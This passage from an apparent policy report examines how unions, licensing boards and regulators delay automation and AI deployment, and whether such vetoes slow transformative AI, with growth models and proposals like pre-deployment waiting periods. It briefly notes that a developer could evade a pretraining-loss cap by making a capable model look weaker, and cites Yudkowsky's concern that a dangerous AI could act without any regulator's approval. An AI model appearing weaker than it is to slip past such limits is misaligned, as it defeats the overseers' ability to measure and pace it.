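One of those measures is a waiting period between finishing a model and using it for AI research. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days at first for any model significantly more capable than earlier ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence.

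| Measure | Milestone | Median delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for each model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
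| 60-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A waiting period has more effect than one late training run because it applies to every new model. Researchers can still use the best existing model while they wait, though, and it is only slightly worse. For the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A company that could exempt minor updates would lose less time.

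A mandatory waiting period before internal deployment would change the legal default without requiring a regulator to judge each model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a version in which the developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, then use the model only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The wait might start at 10 days and later increase to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use for a specific purpose, such as countering a harmful model. The developer could keep training the model during the wait, so the rule would restrict what the model does more than how quickly it improves.

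OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies limit pretraining, based partly on "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which falls as models improve. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI better. In a reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures, which companies seldom share. Kaplan also pointed out that loss does not measure what a model gains from later training, including its skill at science and coding.

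A developer could also cheat a limit on pre-training loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a highly capable model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text worse and so appear weaker than it was. They still think a limit on loss would help, but prefer other measures. The AI Futures Project has separately recommended a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

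Amodei has said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but none of these measures would by itself provide that much time. Gould and Bostock's 126 days is about a third of a year. A longer American slowdown would also use up the country's lead over Chinese developers, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland concludes that making the risk very small would take many years and therefore probably an agreement with China, which would add a foreign government to the veto players.

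## What the cases share and where they differ

Anthropic decided for itself to delay its next model. In most of the other cases, a developer or employer needed somebody else's consent.

| Case | Who held the veto | Default | Delay | Change of form | Bypass | What ended or kept the veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel locomotives | Firemen's union | Old work rules continue during a dispute | None for the engines, 27 years for the first large job cuts | Fireman stays in the cab | One railway ran with replacements | Congress imposed arbitration in 1963 |
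| West Coast ports | Dockworkers' union | Contract limits on methods and crews | Years before 1960, little afterwards | Payments to workers | Trucks and railways took coastal cargo | The union sold its consent |
| East and Gulf Coast ports | Dockworkers' union | Contract bans full automation | Until at least 2030 | An operator for each crane | Arbitration, for lesser machines | Strikes and political support keep it |
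| Sedasys | FDA | Forbidden unless approved | About 3 years | Anesthesia professional on site | Nurses gave propofol with ordinary pumps | Approval in 2013, then poor sales |
| Automated eye exam | AMA coding panel and payers | Legal to sell, but unpaid | Almost 4 years to a national price | None | Quality bonuses | Billing code in 2021, Medicare price in 2022 |
| Autonomous radiology | FDA, and screening authorities in Europe | Forbidden unless approved | Unclear | Radiologist confirms the reading | Certification in Europe | Doubts about safety keep it |
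| AI prescriptions in Utah | State AI office and licensing division | Forbidden without a waiver | None from the medical board | Doctor reviews every renewal | A waiver that did not need the board | The state refused to suspend the pilot |
| AI legal advice | Courts and bar associations | Reserved for lawyers | Open-ended for specialised services, none for general chatbots | General chatbots replace specialised services | Users ask a chatbot | Courts have upheld the rules |
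| Robotaxis | Legislatures and governors, under union pressure | Varies by state | Continuing in New York and Massachusetts | Service in other cities | Other states | Failed bills keep it |
| AI research | The companies themselves | Allowed unless banned | 6 weeks for one training run | None | Research with existing models | No law requires outside approval |

The kind of delay differs between cases. Railways had diesel engines throughout the delay and waited only for lower wage bills, while New Yorkers have no robotaxis at all. Nobody can date the delay in radiology, because it is unclear when software would have been good enough to read scans alone.

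### Legal defaults and lost income

Opponents have the easiest task where the law already forbids the machine, as it does with robotaxis in Massachusetts.

Utah does not fit this pattern. Practising medicine without a licence was illegal there too, but the medical board had no say over the waiver. A ban helps opponents only if they can influence whoever has the power to lift it. The ban does not always have to be a law. The East Coast dockworkers wrote theirs into a contract and enforced it by threatening to strike.

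Professions paid for each service have an obvious reason to resist a machine that performs that service, and radiologists did resist. Ophthalmologists had little to lose from the automated eye exam and supported it.

Dockworkers and firemen earned wages, but they resisted just as hard as groups paid a fee for each service, and they stood to lose their whole jobs. The Utah board members objected to AI renewals that would have cost doctors little income. England's eye-screening programme still relies on human graders, although no fee committee stands in the way. Lost income helps explain which machines a group opposes, but safety concerns and ordinary institutional caution can delay a machine even when lost income is not a factor.

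### Routes around a veto

A veto is much weaker when users can get the same service elsewhere, as people now do when they ask general chatbots legal questions. Governments can also override a veto, as Congress did in the firemen's dispute.

Moving elsewhere works less well for services that people must use where they live, such as taxi rides. The dockworkers' ban is also hard to avoid because it covers container ports along two coasts, leaving shippers few convenient alternatives.

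Evidence from places that allow a technology can still weaken a ban elsewhere. Supporters of robotaxis in Massachusetts cite Waymo's safety record in cities that let it operate. Utah's pilot could provide similar evidence for AI prescriptions if the independent evaluation supports the company's results.

### When a change of form amounts to a ban

In most of the cases, the machine came into use in some form, often with a person working beside it. Whether a company still wants it with that arrangement depends on how much of the machine's value comes from saving labour.

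Suppose a machine costs $120 a day to run, replaces a worker paid $200 a day and saves $150 a day in fuel and repairs. The employer gains $230 a day by replacing the worker and $30 if the worker has to stay, so the employer would buy the machine either way. If the machine saves only $20 a day in fuel and repairs, the employer still gains $100 a day by replacing the worker, but loses $100 a day if the worker has to stay.

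Diesel locomotives were worth using even when rules required an extra crew member. Much of the value of robotaxis comes from removing the driver, so a rule requiring a human operator would come close to a ban. The rule that anesthesia staff be on site when the Sedasys sedation machine was used had the same effect for clinics without such staff.

### Lobbying and technology in 23 countries

A handful of disputes cannot show how much incumbents slow technology in general. *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) covers the spread of 20 technologies in 23 countries over two centuries. Comin and Hobijn could not observe lobbying directly, so they inferred it from a comparison.

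Comin and Hobijn start from the idea that incumbents can defend an old technology only if the new one is not overwhelmingly better. Telephones competed with telegraphs, and cars with railways, but the telegraph was so much faster than the mail that barriers were unlikely to hold it back. If weak institutions simply made a country backward, they should slow both kinds of technology equally. Comin and Hobijn therefore attribute any extra delay for technologies with a close competitor to lobbying.

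Comin and Hobijn looked at four conditions that should make lobbying easier: independent legislators, ineffective courts, less democracy and military rule. Each slowed the spread of technologies with a close competitor significantly more than it slowed the spread of other technologies. In a 2006 draft of their paper, they estimated that lobbying accounted for about half of the observed variation in how far technologies with a close competitor had spread.

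Comin and Hobijn illustrate the argument with railways. In nineteenth-century China, boat owners and officials who profited from canal transport obstructed construction. Portugal was also undemocratic, but by their account it had no navigable rivers and so no such lobby. It ended the century with almost three times as much track as China, which is about a hundred times larger.

The method is valid only if nothing but lobbying affects the two groups of technologies differently. A military government might restrict telephones or foreign suppliers for reasons unrelated to lobbying. When Comin and Hobijn controlled for all lasting differences between countries for each group, the effects of democracy and military rule fell by about half and were no longer statistically significant, but the effect of independent legislators remained. The estimate of one half is therefore better evidence that lobbying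 matters than of how much it matters.

Most of these technologies were legal unless somebody restricted them, so additional veto players would have protected them. The result for legislators, that a legislature answering to nobody was associated with slower adoption, is therefore consistent with Tsebelis, although it seems at first to contradict him.

The study also suggests why general chatbots spread so easily. For someone who cannot afford a lawyer, a free answer at any hour is a very large improvement. A gastroenterologist who already worked with an anesthesiologist had much less to gain from Sedasys.

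### Works councils, unions and robots

Workers who have a say over new machines do not necessarily use it to block them. In Germany, employees of all but the smallest workplaces can elect a works council, which the employer must consult about new technology. The council can also veto dismissals, though a labour court can overrule it. In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) combined workers' employment records with a survey of plants, some of which installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They matched workers in those plants with similar workers in plants without robots, then compared the results in plants with and without a works council.

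Plants with works councils were no less likely to adopt robots. After robots arrived, the councils raised production workers' chance of keeping their jobs by about 4 percentage points. They also prevented wage cuts for workers doing routine manual tasks, whose pay was about 3.5 percent higher than it would have been without a council.

A smaller comparison of the plants themselves suggests that councils influenced how employers automated. Plants with a council had about as many robots per worker as those without, but a larger share were big, productive robots that operate behind a fence. The share of workers in training was 5 percentage points higher in plants with a council before adoption, and about 15 points higher during it. Findeisen and colleagues caution that this comparison does not establish cause and effect, since better-managed firms might both tolerate a council and train their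 staff.

Evidence from other countries supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) uses a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces. Those with a union, works council or similar body were 7 percentage points more likely to use robots than others in the same industry and country. Adjusting for size and other differences between the workplaces reduced the gap to 1.4 points.

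An Italian rule lets workers in firms with more than 15 employees set up a representative body. One study compared firms just above and just below this limit, which should otherwise be alike. Representation had no significant effect on robot purchases but raised the use of advanced digital tools by 6 percentage points, although the results varied with the statistical method.

Some findings conflict with these. Belloc and colleagues cite a German study in which works councils reduced the use of digital technology, except in plants where many jobs were physically demanding. Park, Lee and colleagues found in *Labor Unions and AI Investment* that US companies invested more cautiously in AI after their workers unionised, especially where employees felt insecure. AI investment was more strongly associated with higher company value at unionised companies.

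The difference may come from what the workers can bargain for. A works council can protect its members' jobs inside a plant that automates, much as the West Coast dockworkers protected theirs in 1960. Taxi drivers have no such arrangement with Waymo, which does not employ them, so their most direct protection is to keep its cars out.

### AI that employees bring to work

An employer has to buy and install a robot, but an employee can open a chatbot without asking anyone. Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 10,000 German employees in the second half of 2024 for *Low Barriers, High Stakes*. About 64 percent used AI tools at work, though only 20 percent used them frequently. Only about a third of the users said their employer had introduced their main tool, so roughly four in ten of all the employees surveyed relied mainly on a tool they had found themselves.

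Covington's *German co-determination framework for employers (As of July 2026)* (2026) explains that German employers have to consider works councils' rights when they introduce AI. A tool that an employee starts using on their own initiative may never come before the council. But more employers are adopting AI themselves. *Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben* (Friedrich and Kagerl, 2026) reports that the share of German workplaces using generative AI rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 24 percent in 2025.

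These figures combine licensed and unlicensed jobs, so they cannot show directly whether licensing slows AI use. A simple comparison of the two groups could also mislead. Arntz and colleagues found that highly skilled workers use AI most, and many licensed professions require long training. Doctors and lawyers might therefore use AI more than the average worker even if licensing rules slowed them down. Germany licenses a larger share of its workforce than the United States does, yet AI use there is widespread. Licensing rules mostly restrict who may take responsibility for a service, so a lawyer can draft with AI in a state where an AI company may not advise clients.

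A veto over formal adoption can still matter when most staff already use a chatbot, because AI has a different role when an employer reorganises work around it than when employees choose their own tools. Employees with employer-provided tools used AI more intensively, received more training and reported larger productivity gains.

### How many jobs a licence or a union covers

About 20 percent of American workers hold an occupational licence, according to official figures cited by Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025) in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*. Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025) gives a higher figure of one job in four, and Stangler's older estimate was nearly a third. The sources count differently, since a person can hold a licence that their current job does not require.

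Unions represented 16.5 million American workers in 2025, or 11.2 percent of wage and salary workers, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Workers' resolve drives increase in unionization in 2025*. Some of them, such as many teachers and nurses, also need a licence. If 20 percent of workers need a licence, the two groups together make up between 20 and about 31 percent of the workforce, depending on how much they overlap.

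That range is a rough guide to how far these vetoes reach. A barber's licence does not stop a salon from using AI to take bookings, and many union contracts do not mention AI. But the drivers who opposed Waymo in Massachusetts had no contract with it, and an insurer's refusal to pay can limit the use of software in any clinic.

Licences and unions also cover the workforce unevenly. Health and social services employ just over 10 percent of American workers but about a third of licensed ones, while manufacturing jobs are almost entirely unlicensed. Legal services, finance and office administration are among the sectors most exposed to AI and among the least unionised, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance*. Licences protect lawyers, but an office administrator usually has neither a licence nor a union, so an employer can automate much of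 that work without asking anyone's permission.

Other countries distribute these powers differently. A July 2026 study by Jonathan Hartley and Morris Kleiner, summarised by Conversable Economist, found more licensing in the United States than in Sweden, France, Italy or the United Kingdom, but less than in Japan or Germany. In Germany, works councils also covered 41 percent of workers in 2015. Across the European Union, about a quarter of workplaces with at least ten employees have some form of worker representation.

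### New veto players

Licensing boards usually exist because somebody campaigned for them. Carollo and colleagues traced American licensing laws for more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. For nine of these, including doctors, lawyers and accountants, they also recorded when each state's professional association began. Within five years of an association's founding, the state was about 20 percentage points more likely to regulate the occupation. The founding of a national association had no clear effect.

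The timing suggests that the associations led to regulation, because regulation was not already becoming more likely in those states just before the associations appeared. Civil engineers were an exception, but one consistent with this explanation, since their main society at first worked to defeat licensing. Competition also mattered, as states before 1940 were more likely to regulate occupations that faced an influx of immigrant workers.

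Self-interest was only part of the explanation. Occupations in which mistakes could seriously harm customers were more likely to need a licence, and tended to need one earlier. But states extended licensing to less risky work over time, and they seldom repealed it. They eventually replaced more than half of the milder rules, such as those that only protect a job title, with full licensing.

If AI threatens an occupation as immigration once did, its members may respond in the same way. So far, existing bodies have mostly expanded what they oversee. The American College of Radiology has created an accreditation programme for imaging AI, and New York's chatbot bill would apply professional licensing rules to software. In Tennessee, the board that licensed alarm installers objected to a programmer who sold face recognition to schools and hospitals, although he did not install alarms in the usual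 sense. The law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth told Marketplace that he lost the business because getting a licence would have taken months.

Unions are adding veto points too. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026), weak federal oversight is pushing them to negotiate AI safeguards in their contracts. Allwork.Space's *Union Contracts Emerge as One of Workers' Strongest AI Protections* (2026) describes an agreement that requires management to notify the union and negotiate before introducing an AI system. A duty to negotiate is weaker than a veto, unless the contract also bars the system until the two sides agree.

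Such powers take time to spread. In the early twentieth century, new forms of occupational regulation took an average of about 35 years to reach 25 states, and after 1950 they took about half as long. AI systems may change many times in that period. Automation can also weaken the groups that might resist it. Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025) found in *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* that union membership fell in western European regions more exposed to robots, because employment moved from unionised industries to others.

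### Disputes that nobody hears about

These well-known cases make open conflict look more common than it is, because reporters cover strikes, rejected devices and threats against robot lawyers, but few write about a factory whose works council quietly agrees to new robots. Most of the cases are also American, and the United States gives opponents of a technology unusually many places to intervene.

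The cases also omit projects that developers dropped before applying for a license, and this omission makes vetoes look weaker. A developer who reads the licensing rules and decides to build something else leaves no lawsuit or rejected application behind. Comin and Hobijn's data have a similar gap, since all 20 technologies became important enough for somebody to record their spread.

Suppose companies launch 1,000 AI products, 20 meet organised opposition and 10 of those fail because of it. A study of the known disputes would find that vetoes stopped half of the products it examined, but they stopped only 1 percent of all launches. If developers had also abandoned 100 products before launch because they expected opposition, actual or expected vetoes would have stopped 110 of 1,100 products, or 10 percent. Researchers could count launches and lawsuits from records, but most abandoned products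 leave no such record.

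## Whether slower deployment slows transformative AI

Whether vetoes on AI products delay transformative AI depends on how much developers need the money, data and political support that deployment brings. Even a complete count of the products that vetoes stopped would not show whether transformative AI will arrive later.

### Forecasters who think institutions set the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they call AI "normal", meaning a tool people can keep under control, however large its effects. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises the process they describe: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations and laws gradually adapt.

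In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan distinguishes between trying AI and relying on it. About 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about a quarter more productive. Adoption has grown since then, but the distinction still matters when inferring economic change from the number of users.

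The economist Tyler Cowen also expects slow change, although he is optimistic about the models themselves. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025), he guesses that AI will raise annual economic growth by half a percentage point. He argues that even if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the FDA's approval process would limit how many new drugs reached patients. He also expects cost disease, in which slow-moving sectors such as government and universities take a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper.

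Cowen gave a similar figure in a later talk, a rise in growth from about 2 to 2.5 percent, according to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). After 30 years, the economy would be about 16 percent larger at the faster rate than at the slower one. Cowen's evidence is mainly historical. Electricity took up to forty years to spread, and American growth has stayed near 2 percent through many inventions. He admits that he cannot fully explain why growth has been so steady, so it is hard to know whether AI would break the pattern.

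### Shulman's answer and Yudkowsky's objection

In the 2021 conversation *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the researcher Carl Shulman rejected the claim that regulation would block every large gain from AI. He went through the American economy sector by sector to assess how much was open to automation. Manufacturing was worth trillions of dollars, the law allowed robotic factories, and companies could build them wherever the rules were least restrictive. Finance was worth more than a trillion dollars, and restaurants, grocery stores and hotels about a trillion. Software was worth nearly half a trillion, and hardly any rules governed how companies wrote it.

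Shulman thought that very capable AI could more than double GDP, even with strong cost disease. He added that in medicine and law, a licensed person could pass on the AI's advice. Suppose a doctor spends 20 minutes on a case, and AI reduces this to two minutes of checking and signing. The doctor could then handle ten times as many cases without a change to the licensing law.

This route works only if the rules and the doctor allow a quick check. A rule like the one requiring one operator per crane at East Coast ports would prevent it. A doctor who is liable for mistakes may also want to spend more than two minutes on a case. But Utah's pilot shows that Shulman's arrangement is possible, since a doctor's approval lets the AI do most of the work on a $4 prescription renewal.

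Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought Shulman's list left out the ways things go wrong. He said the same reasoning in early 2020 would have predicted that some country would build vaccine factories quickly and sell doses before the FDA approved them. Shulman replied that pharmaceuticals were in the most regulated tenth of the economy, and that he had correctly bet on vaccines arriving at record speed. Shulman had lost another bet, on how well the United States would control the pandemic.

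The rollout of robotaxis has since lent some support to both Shulman and Yudkowsky. Shulman expected regulators to welcome cars that drove about as safely as people, and many states did. New York and Massachusetts still keep them out, despite Waymo's low rate of serious injuries. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky seriously suggested that AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car.

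Yudkowsky expects economic output to stay on trend until very late. In another 2021 exchange, he disagreed about this with Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback. Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period, which requires growth of about 19 percent a year, before it doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky thought growth might stay around 5 percent until a powerful AI killed everyone. He argued that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy accounted for the rest of the wait.

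Cowen and Yudkowsky therefore both expect institutions to keep growth modest for some time. Cowen thinks slow institutions make a gradual transition likely, but Yudkowsky thinks a dangerous system would not need a regulator's approval, so slow growth is weak evidence about how close the danger is. GDP figures alone cannot settle this disagreement, because both men expect them to look ordinary for years.

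### Clancy and Besiroglu on explosive growth

In *The Great Inflection* (2023), economist Matt Clancy and AI forecaster Tamay Besiroglu debated what would happen if AI could do most or all human tasks. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate, sustained for a decade or more. At 20 percent a year, an economy grows about sixfold in ten years. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent, and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent.

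Clancy's argument starts with invention. Suppose each new technology requires many tasks, and machines take over half of them. Progress doubles if the people who did those tasks all move to the remaining ones, but is no faster if they do nothing else, because the remaining tasks take as long as before. New ideas become harder to find, however, which can cancel the gain from steady automation. This could explain why a century of automation did not raise American growth above 2 percent.

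Explosive growth would therefore need much faster automation or the automation of nearly everything. Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to prevent this. Some are regulatory, such as licences, planning permission and clinical trials, while others are not, such as the time crops take to grow. He does not think any one of them would be enough to prevent explosive growth. In sectors where nothing obstructs AI, he expects prices to fall so far that those sectors become a small part of GDP.

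Besiroglu replied that enough digital workers could raise output tenfold or even a hundredfold if a quarter of tasks could not be automated. He also expected the money at stake to help companies change or bypass regulation. The cost of training a given AI system was falling by about 60 percent a year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $10,000 after a decade, and restrictions on building AI would be very hard to enforce. But cheaper training would not remove a licensing board's power to decide who may sign a prescription.

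### What a closed quarter of the economy costs

Suppose vetoes keep AI out of a quarter of the economy while the rest becomes ten times as productive. Between 20 and 31 percent of American workers have a licence or union representation, so a quarter is within that range, although many of these workers can use AI. Without the vetoes, output would rise tenfold.

How much a closed quarter reduces this depends on how easily people can replace its services with something else. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 1, known as the Cobb-Douglas case, people always spend a quarter of their income on the closed sectors, and output rises by 10^0.75, or 5.6 times. At 0.5, replacement is harder, and output rises by

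1 / (0.25 + 0.75/10) = 3.1 times.

Even if the open sectors became infinitely productive and the term 0.75/10 shrank to zero, output could not exceed 1/0.25, or four times its original level. With a tenfold productivity gain in the open sectors, people would already spend 77 percent of their income on the closed quarter, an extreme case of cost disease.

That calculation keeps all workers in their original sectors. If workers AI replaces can move into the closed sectors, those sectors produce more. At an elasticity of 0.5, output then rises 4.2 times, with a limit of 16 times.

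| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in output, workers stay | Limit, workers stay | Rise in output, workers move | Limit, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 times | None | 5.6 times | None |
| 0.5 | 3.1 times | 4 times | 4.2 times | 16 times |
| 0.2 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 3.5 times | 5.7 times |

A licence that keeps AI out of an occupation also makes it harder for workers to enter. A programmer who loses their job cannot become a doctor in a year, so medicine may be closer to the columns where workers stay. Dock work takes less training, but the union's contract affects who can enter it.

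Besiroglu's tenfold gain is possible in this example, but at an elasticity of 0.5, with workers free to move, the open sectors would have to become about 130 times as productive. A hundredfold gain would be impossible. But the example fits Besiroglu's warning that bottlenecks can end in sudden bursts of growth. If the closed quarter opened and quickly caught up with the rest, output would jump from 3.1 to 10 times its original level.

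The limits are not permanent, because people look for substitutes when services are expensive. Coey (2025) argues that large gains in one sector create strong incentives to replace the output of slower ones, while admitting that code cannot replace a house. People who ask a chatbot legal questions have already found a substitute for some of what lawyers sell.

### Recent growth forecasts

The economist Charles Jones calls hard-to-automate tasks "weak links". In slides for Stanford (2026), Jones calculates that unlimited software would make the United States only about 2 percent richer, because software is 2 percent of GDP. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes another of his examples, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent. The formula above gives a 19 percent gain from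 unlimited output in half the economy when the elasticity is about 0.2 and workers do not move to other work.

Forecasts from the same kind of model can differ widely. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) discusses a paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is only 4 percent higher by 2040. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) notes that annual growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner.

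*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, found a median forecast of 2.5 percent annual growth in every group. Assuming AI surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks, economists forecast growth of 3.5 percent for 2050 and AI experts 5.3 percent, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Disagreement about how capable AI would affect the economy explained more of the spread in forecasts than disagreement about how fast AI would improve.

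Many people who expect rapid AI progress still do not expect explosive growth. But their forecasts combine vetoes with many other bottlenecks, so they do not show how much faster the economy would grow if licensing boards and unions withdrew their objections. The forecasts also give little evidence about whether slow growth would hold back AI research.

### Revenue and a three-month delay

A developer with better AI can sell more of it, then spend the revenue on computing power and data to improve it further. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) include this loop in their model of AI progress in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They warn that even small obstacles to deployment will slow revenue and further investment if computing power remains important. The leading AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year.

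Suppose blocked markets permanently reduce a company's research spending by a quarter, but spending still triples every year. The company needs to grow by a factor of 4/3 to make up the difference, which takes

ln(4/3) / ln 3 = 0.26 years,

or about three months. It reaches every later level of spending three months late, and the delay never gets longer. If progress depends on the level of spending, each new generation of AI also arrives about three months late.

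The vetoes in this report's cases would probably cut research spending by less than a quarter. Software companies can buy AI without asking a licensing board, and doctors and lawyers can buy assistive AI. A developer could also protect its research by cutting other spending. Even a much larger loss would not change the result dramatically as long as growth continued. If research spending triples each year, halving it would cause a delay of ln 2 / ln 3 years, or about seven and a half months.

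The delay becomes much longer if vetoes slow the growth of spending itself. If spending grew 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, the company would take about 20 percent longer to reach any given budget, so six years instead of five, or twelve instead of ten. Growth could slow in this way if developers ran out of open markets and depended increasingly on closed ones. Lower revenue could also lead to weaker products, which would reduce revenue further.

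*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that AI would reach 50 percent success on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. It would reach 80 percent success seven years later than the earlier trend suggested.

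These dates are probably too late. Whitfill and colleagues started from a time horizon that doubled every seven months, while METR now measures a doubling about every 3.6 months. They also assume that computing power for experiments is the only input that limits algorithmic research, so in their model AI researchers cannot make up for a shortage of chips. They tested part of the model on two families of language models and found roughly the expected relationship, but two families are not much evidence. The more useful result is that a lasting slowdown in growth can matter far more than a single cut in spending.

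### Whether AI research can pay its own way

Deployment revenue would matter less if AI could speed up its own development without more money or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. They multiply three effects: the effect of research effort on algorithms, of better algorithms on AI, and of better AI on research effort. Progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds 1.

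They estimate the effect of research effort on algorithms at about 1 and the effect of algorithms on AI capabilities at about 6.5. For each point gained on an index of AI capabilities to lead to at least one more, it must raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive after its models had gained 16 points. That is about 9 percent per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

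This suggests that AI research still depended on growing budgets and more chips in September 2026, when Cunningham and colleagues published their rough estimate. They think the engineers overestimated their gain, which would put AI further below the threshold, but they also think the effect of each point is rising. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before, but this does not settle the question because the company's computing power was also growing.

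If AI crosses the threshold for explosive growth, even broad vetoes may do little to stop it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy in which AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Growth became explosive, and within six years it reached a singularity, the point at which output in the model becomes infinite. Vetoes that kept AI out of a quarter of the economy would still leave far more than 5 percent open to it.

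Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the same point without a model. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes his view that society could easily slow the use of AI in medicine and law, but automating AI research would be enough to set off rapid progress. The simulation supports him only if its assumptions hold, particularly that AI can do all software research and that a shortage of chips does not stop it.

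### Investor confidence

AI companies have paid for most of their research with investors' money, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A blocked market therefore affects research partly by changing investors' expectations. An investor who wants a return of 20 percent a year will pay about 42 percent less for the same profits if they arrive three years later. If the delayed market accounts for a quarter of the profits the investor expects, the company is worth about 10 percent less to that investor.

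A company can usually still raise money after its value falls by 10 percent. The effect would be larger if investors took one refusal as a sign that many other markets would close. Pear Therapeutics, which had no other large market, went bankrupt when insurers would not pay for its software. A developer whose model writes code, answers customers and drafts contracts depends much less on any one payer.

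Investors may also already expect slow adoption. Cowen argued in 2025 that market prices did not imply a very rapid transformation. If he was right, a new licensing dispute would not surprise investors, and research budgets would fall only after worse news.

### Data from use

Developers also learn from how people use their products. Narayanan argues that AI has largely finished learning from the internet and now needs to learn by doing. Self-driving cars took decades partly because companies had to find and fix problems on real roads. If a city bans robotaxis, developers lose the chance to learn about its streets and weather.

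*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which using machines for a task produces data that makes them better at it. When the economy needs every task and cannot easily replace one with another, companies have a reason to use machines for tasks they still do badly, and automation eventually spreads to every task. When tasks are easy to substitute, machines may instead concentrate on a few tasks with plenty of data. A veto could produce the same concentration by law, because a company cannot collect data from a service it is barred from offering.

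The loss affects some capabilities more than others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter across the economy. An AI laboratory can test code on its own computers, but it cannot find out by itself whether a treatment has helped a patient after a year.

A ban on autonomous medical AI would therefore mostly delay better medical AI. It would slow AI research only if skills learned from patients also made AI a better researcher. That is possible, since good judgement about uncertain evidence is useful in both medicine and research. An AI that became very good at research might also find ways to learn medicine from much less data.

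### Political backlash

Disputes over deployment could also lead to restrictions on AI research. Leicht compares AI with nuclear power, whose growth in the United States stalled after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island despite the government's strong interest in the technology. He warns that public support for AI could disappear as quickly after a disaster or a change of government.

Some organisations oppose both deployment and development. Public Citizen objected to Utah's prescription pilot in 2026, then joined the lawsuit that seeks to halt work on the most advanced models. Local opposition has also affected data centres, which supply the computing power that research needs. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

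Vetoes might also reduce this pressure. Leicht argues that even people who want rapid deployment should give incumbents a real political outlet. A drivers' union that can keep robotaxis out of Massachusetts has less reason to campaign against the companies that train language models. A union that nobody will negotiate with may see a national moratorium as its best option. But success can also encourage a union to ask for more, and the cases in this report are too recent to show which happens more often.

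Governments also have reasons to resist a backlash. In the talk New Savanna describes, Cowen calls AI "plan A" for stabilising public debt. A government that needs faster growth to pay its debts may overrule a licensing board, or protect the laboratories while leaving the board alone. Besiroglu raises the possibility that people whose labour loses its value will also lose political influence. In that case, vetoes would be strongest early in the transition and weaken as AI improved.

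### Hidden progress or time to adapt

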